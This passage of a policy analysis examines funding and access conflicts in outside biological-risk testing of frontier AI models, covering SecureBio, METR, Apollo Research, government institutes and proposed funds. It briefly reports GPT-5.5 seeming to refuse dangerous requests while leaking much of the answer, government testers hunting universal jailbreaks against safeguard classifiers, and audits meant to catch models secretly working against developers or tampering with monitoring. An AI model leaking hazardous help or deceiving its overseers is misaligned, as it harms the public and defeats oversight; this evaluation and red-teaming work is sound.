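Softening a report could also cost the nonprofit money if anyone found out. If exposure cost it all its other income, $2.4 million a year, the loss would total $12 million at the same carry-over factor, so a chance of exposure above 1.25% would outweigh the $150,000. This deterrent is weaker than the low threshold suggests, because outsiders rarely see the evidence behind a report on an unreleased model, and a mild sentence that the evaluator can defend is unlikely to cause a scandal.

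Nobody outside the developer knows the value of *p*, and the developer never has to explain why it hired someone else. A supplier that believes the risk is 5% will act accordingly, even if the risk is actually zero. The developer can also cut back without dropping a supplier, for instance by offering four days of access instead of the previous ten. Only a handful of companies buy this work, so a supplier can't easily replace one of them.

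### Where SecureBio's money comes from

SecureBio has two divisions. The AI team tests models and writes benchmarks, and Detection looks for new pathogens by sequencing genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. The table includes the sums already mentioned and some new ones.

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | $17.2 million | Detection |
| Open Philanthropy, November 2024 | $4 million over three years | General support |
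| Open Philanthropy, February 2025 | $3.43 million | Nucleic Acid Observatory, the detection programme |
| Open Philanthropy | $570,000 | Early-warning project |
| US government order, October 2025 | $331,800 | Not described |
| Open Philanthropy, two small grants | $55,550 | Expert comparison and public dashboard |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Not published | AI team, several years |
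| Frontier Model Forum, several grants | Not published | AI team |
| Developers' fees and licences | Not published | AI team |
| EU AI Office contract | Share not published | AI team, three years |

The two large detection grants from before 2026 appear in Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* and Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — Pathogen Early Warning Project*. Mueller and Donoughe report that the Forum's grants paid for research on agents, work on operational security and follow-ups to earlier pilots.

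All the income with a public figure comes from charities or governments. The AI team's income from developers matters most to its independence, but no figure for it is public, so nobody outside SecureBio can say what share of the team's budget one developer provides. The four assessments of OpenAI's models in 2026 might have brought in between $72,000 and $1 million. With the invented values of 5% and 0.8, the expected loss from one blunt report on OpenAI would be $18,000 at the bottom of that range and $250,000 at the top.

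Government contracts reduce the dependence, because a European official has no reason to punish SecureBio for embarrassing OpenAI. Charitable money does too, but some of it is arguably tied to AI companies. Jeff Kaufman, who leads Detection, thinks a strict definition of money with such ties should include donations from Anthropic's employees and probably grants from Coefficient Giving.

### Who paid for the GPT-5.5 assessment

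OpenAI only implied in its survey answers that it paid SecureBio. Kaufman has since confirmed that OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment, and that a company typically pays when SecureBio evaluates its models. SecureBio describes its practice a little differently. It says it asks for-profit firms to cover costs in some engagements and accepts no funding in others.

SecureBio is paid at cost, so it has no profit to lose. But the payments cover the salaries of scientists it would otherwise have to fund from grants, so losing that income would still hurt its finances.

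SecureBio promises in its rules to include a funding statement in every public report, but its GPT-5.5 report has none. SecureBio doesn't say who paid in its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment either, though the summary refers readers to a longer report on its website, where such a statement would belong. In the summary, SecureBio thanks OpenAI's preparedness team for the opportunity and looks forward to "further engagement with frontier model firms", which is ordinary courtesy but also what a supplier would write if it wanted more work.

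The report on the GPT-5.5 assessment should have included a sentence on who paid for it. Readers instead learned this from the head of a different division, who mentioned it while defending a separate grant.

### The OpenAI Foundation's grant

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of the company OpenAI. According to Kaufman, the two have almost identical boards. In 2026 the Foundation gave Detection $17.2 million, more than twice the combined value of Open Philanthropy's three largest grants in the table. SecureBio plans to spend the money over about a year, cutting the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. It also plans to sequence far more material each week, collect swabs in three more cities and hire outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit.

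Kaufman first discussed the idea in May 2025 with Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. When Kaufman shared his notes, his colleagues mainly replied that OpenAI could start by not making models that help people cause pandemics. Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. Shavit and Zaremba later moved to the Foundation, where Zaremba leads work on AI resilience.

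Kaufman and SecureBio describe several protections:

- SecureBio may spend the money only on Detection, and keeps it in a separate account.
- The grant puts no limits on what anyone at SecureBio can publish or say.
- The two divisions have separate leaders, budgets and deliverables.
- Detection's staff don't review the AI team's reports before publication.

Kaufman adds that the Foundation asked to review SecureBio's policies because it wanted to be sure they were strong enough.

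If a harsh report on an OpenAI model cut the chance of a second grant of the same size by two percentage points, a figure invented for this example, Detection's expected funding would fall by $344,000. That is more than the high estimate for one whole assessment. The AI team would lose nothing because it has its own budget.

The separation isn't complete, however. The executive director is responsible for the whole organisation, so he presumably has to deal with the combined losses. The AI team's leaders knew about the grant application while the team was testing GPT-5.5. Mueller and Donoughe report that the team also helped build a tool that sorts the suspicious sequences found by the detection programme.

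Detection also benefits when models look dangerous. In announcing the grant, SecureBio cites its own finding that frontier models outscore every human expert it has tested as a reason the world needs early warning. So SecureBio has some incentive to exaggerate danger as well as to play it down. Kaufman asks readers to watch for both, including reports that are unfairly negative because SecureBio is overcorrecting.

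### Kaufman and his critics

In April 2026, SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request and then gave away much of the answer. This is Kaufman's main evidence that the grant didn't affect the AI team, because he regards that month as the most sensitive stage of the negotiations, after months of encouraging signals and before a decision.

This is some evidence that SecureBio wasn't badly frightened of offending OpenAI, since it could easily have left the point out. But it is one case, and the same report called the refusals "relatively robust" overall. Nobody can compare the report with the one SecureBio would have written with no grant pending. Kaufman says he isn't close to the AI team's work, so his account of its thinking is second-hand. The report also didn't mention the pending grant, so readers couldn't take it into account.

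One critic replied that the dependence of evaluations on developers' payments was an "actively bad situation" that disclosure doesn't improve, and that real independence would take a grant lasting several years. Kaufman answered that SecureBio had asked for only one year of funding, and that this might have been a strategic mistake. The critic is more convincing on this point, because with a one-year grant SecureBio would have to apply for funding again within months. The invented example above suggests how much a longer commitment would help.

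The critic also asked what would have happened without OpenAI's money. Kaufman estimated that refusing only OpenAI-linked funding would have delayed Detection's work by about six months. Refusing all funding linked to AI companies would have made fundraising extremely hard and probably forced the division to shrink or change its work. A six-month delay matters when the aim is to catch an engineered pandemic early, but SecureBio could have coped with it.

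Kaufman has promised to object publicly, and to resign if necessary, if anyone uses Detection's funding to put pressure on the AI team. The critic thought resignation would achieve little because someone with fewer scruples would replace him. The promise probably discourages explicit threats. It would help much less against what Kaufman considers the real danger, a drift towards generosity that nobody asks for, because no single event would prompt him to resign.

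Their largest disagreement was about OpenAI's behaviour. The critic feared that the grant would encourage the company to push ahead with dangerous biological capabilities. Kaufman agreed that OpenAI has been reckless but called the grant negligible compared with the commercial pressures on the company. He worries more that OpenAI could cite the grant to deflect criticism, even though the Foundation made it. A natural place to do so would be *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI's plan for using AI to prepare for biological threats, which lists spotting new threats earlier among the benefits of AI.

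On whether the AI team feels free to criticise OpenAI, Kaufman said its members had repeatedly urged him to accept the grant because they didn't expect it to affect their work. He added that how comfortable any evaluator feels criticising AI companies is a complicated question that he isn't the right person to answer.

The OpenAI Foundation also plans to support independent testing and evaluation of models, and SecureBio's AI team would be an obvious candidate for that money. If the team received it, the separation between SecureBio's two divisions would offer no protection, because the Foundation would be funding the evaluators directly.

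### Access matters more than fees

Kaufman considers payment the lesser problem. He worries most, "by far", that AI companies choose who gets access and under what conditions, which gives evaluators a strong reason to stay on good terms with them. His impression is that companies commonly allow too little time because they want to release quickly, or offer only a model with its safeguards on. SecureBio, for example, had one week with GPT-5.5 and no helpful-only version.

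Kaufman would prefer a law that requires companies to admit evaluators. Officials could then decide which payments and donations evaluators may accept, and when someone must step aside. He thinks such a system would probably have allowed the Foundation's grant.

METR's record supports his ranking. The nonprofit, which tests AI agents, takes no payment for its risk assessments. Yet its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of risks inside several developers, acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships shaped the project. METR let companies leave the pilot silently, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims.

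If *R* counts only fees, it is zero for METR, so the model gives a sensible answer only if *R* also includes whatever else the evaluator would lose. For METR, that is the ability to do much of its work. METR's website lists 22 assessments, 19 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone can download these models' weights, so an evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission and can remove the refusals itself.

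### Selling the safeguard and testing it

SecureBio has another conflict that would remain even if every developer had to let it test their models. Its AI team delivered training datasets and lists of dangerous topics that developers used to filter training data, and it also assesses developers' models. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists both measurement and mitigation as parts of the team's work.

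If a model that used SecureBio's list still gives dangerous help, the assessment may show that SecureBio's product failed. An evaluator in that position has a reason to look for another cause, such as how the developer applied the filter. Selling safeguard data also puts more of its income at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a developer pays a supplier $50,000 a year for assessments. At *p* = 5% and *d* = 0.8, a blunt report has an expected cost of $12,500. If the same developer also buys $200,000 of safeguard data a year and would take all its business elsewhere, the expected cost rises fivefold, to $62,500. Someone who knew only the assessment fee would miss most of that cost.

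A supplier can also gain from reporting weak safeguards, because the developer may hire it to improve them, particularly if the supplier designed the test that showed the weakness. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, on which GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, is also a recommendation about what developers should filter out and what models should refuse. A developer that wanted a better score would naturally ask SecureBio for help.

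None of this makes the 66% wrong, and a specialist organization that understands the danger may well be best placed both to design a filter and to test one. But readers need to know when the same organization has done both for one model. Mueller and Donoughe don't name the models SecureBio's data was used for, so readers of the GPT-5.6 Sol results can't tell whether OpenAI received it.

The separation between Detection and the AI team doesn't help here, because both activities happen within the AI team. In its published principles, SecureBio promises to disclose relevant conflicts other than funding, but it sets no specific rule for models it has helped make safer. If a developer can't find another competent evaluator to test the filter, SecureBio could at least state the connection beside the score.

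### Three policies on money

Outside evaluators differ in how they treat money from developers. Apollo Research, which mostly tests whether models deceive people, set out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The table compares these rules with SecureBio's and METR's.

| | SecureBio | Apollo Research | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for assessments | Costs only, in some engagements | Fair market value, generally | None |
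| Fees tied to results | Refuses | Refuses | Takes no fees |
| Other money from companies it tests | Takes licence fees; Detection accepts a grant from OpenAI's Foundation | Refuses unrelated grants and investments | Refuses |
| Donations from developers' employees | Accepts, judging by Kaufman's remarks | Not mentioned | Refuses |
| Staff with a financial interest | Covered, if at all, in a separate policy | Must step aside from that evaluation | Covered, if at all, in a separate policy |
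| Free use of models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Accepts |

Apollo Research argues that evaluators should earn a fair price, as they would in an established industry. A higher fee gives a supplier more to lose if a client leaves, but a supplier that only recovers its costs can't build up savings. A supplier with a year's salaries in the bank can afford to lose a client, so Apollo's approach works best if suppliers save some of what they earn.

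Apollo's refusal of other grants goes further than SecureBio's rules. The wording of its rule might still permit a gift like the OpenAI Foundation's, because the Foundation is legally separate from the company Apollo tests, but accepting one would clearly go against the rule's purpose. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose that can also take investors. The rule bars investment from the companies Apollo evaluates but doesn't mention investors who own shares in those companies.

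METR has the strictest funding rules, and it has tightened them. In an undated fundraising post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote that it was open to donations from employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR now rejects any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with a small income from the European AI Office.

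The policy limits how many people METR can hire, because it depends on fundraising and, as Barnes explained, competes for staff with AI companies whose pay is rising quickly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for evaluators "unpredictable and insufficient". METR also accepts large amounts of free model use, which a company could withdraw at any time. It uses this for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and Barnes counted it among METR's conflicting incentives.

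SecureBio could probably afford to follow METR's rule and refuse payment for its pre-release assessments. It did four for OpenAI in 2026, and even the high estimate of what they brought in is less than one year of Open Philanthropy's general grant. Giving up licence fees as well might be much harder, but nobody has published how much they bring in. A biology evaluator that refused payment would still depend on developers for access. METR refused payment but still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

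### Large consultancies

For a firm like Deloitte, this work is a tiny part of the business. Deloitte earns tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, while its largest published contract for this kind of testing, with the British government, is worth £950,000. Ten contracts of that size from one developer would be well under a tenth of one per cent of its revenue, so the firm could give up any of them. It also has a valuable reputation with clients outside AI, and a scandal over a softened report could cost it far more than the contract is worth.

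A team of perhaps a few dozen specialists within the firm writes the report, though, and the partner in charge may have to show that the practice covers its costs. If half the practice's revenue comes from one developer, that partner has much the same financial reason to keep the client as the director of a small nonprofit would. The firm can protect the partner by not judging the practice on whether a particular client returns, but outsiders can't check whether it does this.

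A consultancy may also sell the same developer much more than testing, such as tax advice, security work or help selling its models to businesses, and *R* should include all of it. Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 bioweapons trial and later advised Meta. Neither developer has published the value of that work or of anything else it buys from Deloitte. SecureBio discloses that developers sometimes pay it for assessments, and Kaufman has named a case. There is no known comparable statement about Deloitte's biological testing for developers.

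## Other ways to pay for and assign the tests

A developer that orders a biological test usually pays for it, picks the evaluator, grants access to the model and approves what the evaluator publishes. Each alternative takes away only some of these powers. The table summarizes the alternatives and a pollution experiment in India that tested one of them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who grants access | Who publishes |
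|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | Developer, unless the evaluator declines payment | Developer | Developer | Developer, or the evaluator with approval |
| Government institute tests the model | Taxpayers | Developer and government agree | Developer | Mostly the developer |
| Government hires a supplier | Taxpayers | Government | Developer, unless a law compels it | Government |
| Pooled industry fund (proposed) | Developers together | The fund | Developer | Not settled |
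| Standard written by evaluators | No change | No change | No change | Evaluator, after redactions |
| European code of practice | Developer | Developer, from qualified candidates | Developer, under a commitment | Developer reports to the regulator |
| Embedded evaluators | Varies; METR takes no fees | Developer | Developer | Evaluator, after redactions; SecureBio needs approval |
| Gujarat pollution audits (experiment) | Central pool | Chance | The plant, by law | Auditor reports to the regulator |

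### Government institutes

The British AI Security Institute and CAISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Taxpayers fund both, so neither loses income when a developer dislikes a finding.

In May 2025 the British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that summer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards and its system for banning accounts so that the testers could attack one layer at a time.

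The institute looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. The teams met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, by comparison, lasted six working days.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could see the score the filters gave each attempt, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to working. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of fixing only that fault.

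This is much better access than paid suppliers have described. But both accounts come from the developers, who published them on the same day. OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger and that universal attacks had become hard to find without triggering many warnings. It doesn't say how many attacks still worked at the end.

Weekly meetings help fix faults, but they also make the institute a collaborator. An institute that has helped design a filter for months will find it harder to call the filter inadequate. SecureBio might have the same difficulty after supplying a developer's filtering data. The agreements are also voluntary, so a developer can end them.

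### Governments as customers

Governments also hire the suppliers that developers use, including Deloitte and SecureBio. A government buyer can choose a supplier by open competition and decide what to publish.

A government contract doesn't by itself give the supplier access to an unreleased model, though. The supplier also keeps its other customers, so the EU AI Office could receive a SecureBio assessment of a company that pays SecureBio for licences. A government could require bidders to disclose their income from each developer. That would be more practical than refusing bids from anyone a developer had paid in the past two years, which in biology would probably exclude the most experienced bidders.

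Public buyers also withhold information. For example, the account of CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5 is one sentence long. Taxpayers who fund such work may therefore learn no more than they would from a private contract.

### A common fund

In July 2025 Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year would each pay roughly $10 million to $50 million.

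This would be plenty for biology. Even at the high estimates given earlier, $10 million would pay for about 40 one-week assessments or three planning trials with 240 people each. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a levy on capital spending would charge them too little unless it also counted rent.

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Forum's AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute initially ran, is a precedent. Assessors would have to meet published criteria and rotate between companies after a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

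Rotation would be hard in biology because few suppliers can do the work. If the fund made SecureBio leave OpenAI after three years, it would need a replacement with virologists, secure facilities and a set of unpublished questions. The fund might do more good by first spending some of the money on training a second and third supplier.

The proposal also lets developers control access to their models. A developer that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could offer only four days of testing and a model that refuses half the questions. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a fund with no legal authority could only ask for it, or threaten to announce that it hadn't received it.

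### Random assignment in Gujarat

The best evidence on separating payment for an audit from the choice of auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly audits by private firms, which the plants hired and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

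The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Technicians returned to some plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

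Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeated measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

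The finding about incentives probably applies to AI too. In the earlier formula for the cost of a blunt report, *p* is the added chance of losing the client. If a lottery assigns the work and a pooled fund pays for it, a developer can't drop an evaluator for being blunt, so *p* falls close to zero however much the client is worth. The formula applies to nonprofits as well as auditing firms.

Repeat measurement could partly carry over to biological risk testing. A second evaluator could rerun a fifth of SecureBio's virology questions on the same checkpoint, though the comparison would have to allow for honest differences, like the one between SecureBio's and OpenAI's scores for Astra. But no instrument measures "meaningful help to novices". Two virologists could read the same conversations and honestly disagree about how dangerous the model is, so a rule that paid them for agreeing might just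 make them cautious.

Gujarat had three conditions that AI lacks. The law required plants to admit the auditors, whereas most biological testers work at the developer's invitation. Gujarat also had enough auditing firms for random assignment to matter, while choosing at random between SecureBio and one or two others wouldn't change much. Finally, Gujarat's regulator received the auditors' readings and could punish a plant.

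The original problem may also differ in scale. The old Gujarat system was largely corrupt, but there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results. If their main fault is slightly generous wording, a lottery would help less. The experiment also tested the new rules mainly as a package, so it can't show how well central payment would work alone. This makes its results harder to apply to the pooled fund, which has central payment and independent selection but no repeat measurements.

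### Rules that evaluators write

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It requires, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". SecureBio applies this by asking for versions of a model without filters or safety training, and it promises to say publicly if its access was inadequate. Charnock and colleagues point out that a shared standard also saves time, because developers and evaluators have less to negotiate for each model.

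AEF-1 binds only the evaluator, and a developer can decline its terms. Its strength depends on how many competent evaluators insist on it. If every biology supplier refused contracts that let developers suppress unfavourable findings, developers would have to change the contracts or go without the tests, but as long as one good consultancy accepts the old terms, they can hire it instead. The standard also seems to have little enforcement. The missing funding statement in SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report has had no known consequence.

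*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, including how testers ran them and how the results affected decisions. The team included staff of SecureBio and METR. A developer that followed the standard would make its summaries easier to check, but the standard does not cover payment or the selection of testers.

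### Duties in law

The European Union's code of practice is the strongest of the current rules for biology. Signatories must assess their most capable models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, among other risks. They commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The code's example of a proper search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days.

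The developer still chooses the evaluator and normally pays. It must explain its choice to the AI Office and pass on any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The public is entitled only to a summary, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, but the AI Act's duty to evaluate such models still applies to it.

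The AI Act goes further than the code on access. It lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access needed. Of the arrangements described here, only this one could let a public body have biologists test a model over the developer's objection. The consortium of FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI gives the AI Office the expertise to use that power. The power is less useful before a release, because the Commission can usually investigate only models already on the market.

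American state laws are weaker on biological testing. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own safety policy would have to look at the policy's biological thresholds, but could probably do so by reading records, without testing the model. California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol in a state register. This could help buyers avoid unqualified firms, but it wouldn't require any tests or change who pays for them.

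### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei compared the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic can withdraw access from the evaluator METR at any time. Gyges also noted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

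On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments: internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. The controls cover biosecurity and chemical threats, so an auditor should look at both. But the auditor's task is to find out whether the controls work, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company could satisfy that without any new measurement of uplift.

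The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can still shape what counts as reasonable conduct, which could matter if someone sued a developer. The government's new Super Intelligence Force has until early February 2027 to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, has talked about turning the commitments into action and about mandatory reporting of incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Biological tests are meant to find a danger before there is an incident to report.

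Anthropic acted on its pledge within five weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The top tier adds employee-like access. METR is in the top tier and SecureBio is in the lowest.

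OpenAI followed on 16 November with embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four will mainly study whether its models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would detect when they don't. None of the four specialises in biology. The table compares two arrangements at each company, using the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Apollo's statement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

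| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Whether models secretly work against their developer | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment |
| Size | Six people | Not given | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
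| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk team; no customer data or model architecture | Limited | Agreed areas only | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Needs approval | Redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of some teams and chooses which employees they can talk to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce and Apollo Research disclose similar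 restrictions themselves. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge, but he welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily.

Some of the terms are still better than those in OpenAI's published contract excerpts. Transluce can report which access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's agreement forbids redacting a finding only because it is unfavourable, and the excerpts contain no such limit. OpenAI could offer its biological evaluators these terms without having them work in its offices.

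The companies have also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a period. The delay makes sense for a jailbreak, which would help attackers if an evaluator published it too early, but less sense for a finding that a model knows more virology than any human expert, which a company can't fix quickly.

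SecureBio is the only biology specialist known to be part of either programme. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, and Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. For now, SecureBio has weaker publication rights than METR, which mainly studies AI agents.

METR can also refuse fees more easily. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, many times SecureBio's largest known general grant. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent, meaning they shouldn't hold Anthropic's equity or depend on it financially. A biology evaluator with METR's funding could meet that requirement at every developer at once.

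### How much assurance the tests give

*Frontier AI Auditing* sorts outside checks into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some documents | Abilities that take skilled probing to reveal; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
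| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Internal records, staff interviews, the model with all safeguards removed | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, including the model's internal workings | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

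The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, the top two levels are currently unachievable, but AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 if investment starts soon.

The paper lists private biology tests as an example of AAL-1 work, so SecureBio's assessments belong at or just below that level. At AAL-1 the evaluator also sees the model's chain of thought and word probabilities, and interviews staff about who makes safety decisions. SecureBio doesn't report doing any of this for GPT-5.5, and its testing window was shorter than the few weeks the paper describes. The earlier rough cost estimate for such a job is also below the paper's range for AAL-1.

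The British institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards had some features of AAL-2, since it lasted for months and included models without their protections. But it examined only the safeguards, and in its account of the work OpenAI doesn't mention any review of how it decides on a release. METR's work inside Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2 as a whole.

An AAL-2 auditor must have several sources of income and disclose the terms of its engagement. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. OpenAI covered SecureBio's costs for assessing GPT-5.5, so that assessment couldn't count as AAL-3 no matter how much access OpenAI added.

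The paper expects an AAL-2 auditor to bring in subcontractors for specialised subjects such as biosafety. Anthropic already works with both METR and SecureBio, which could fill these two roles. If METR hired SecureBio's virologists for the biological part of its risk assessment, their findings could be published under METR's terms, which give Anthropic no veto. Anthropic would first have to let the virologists see what METR's staff see.
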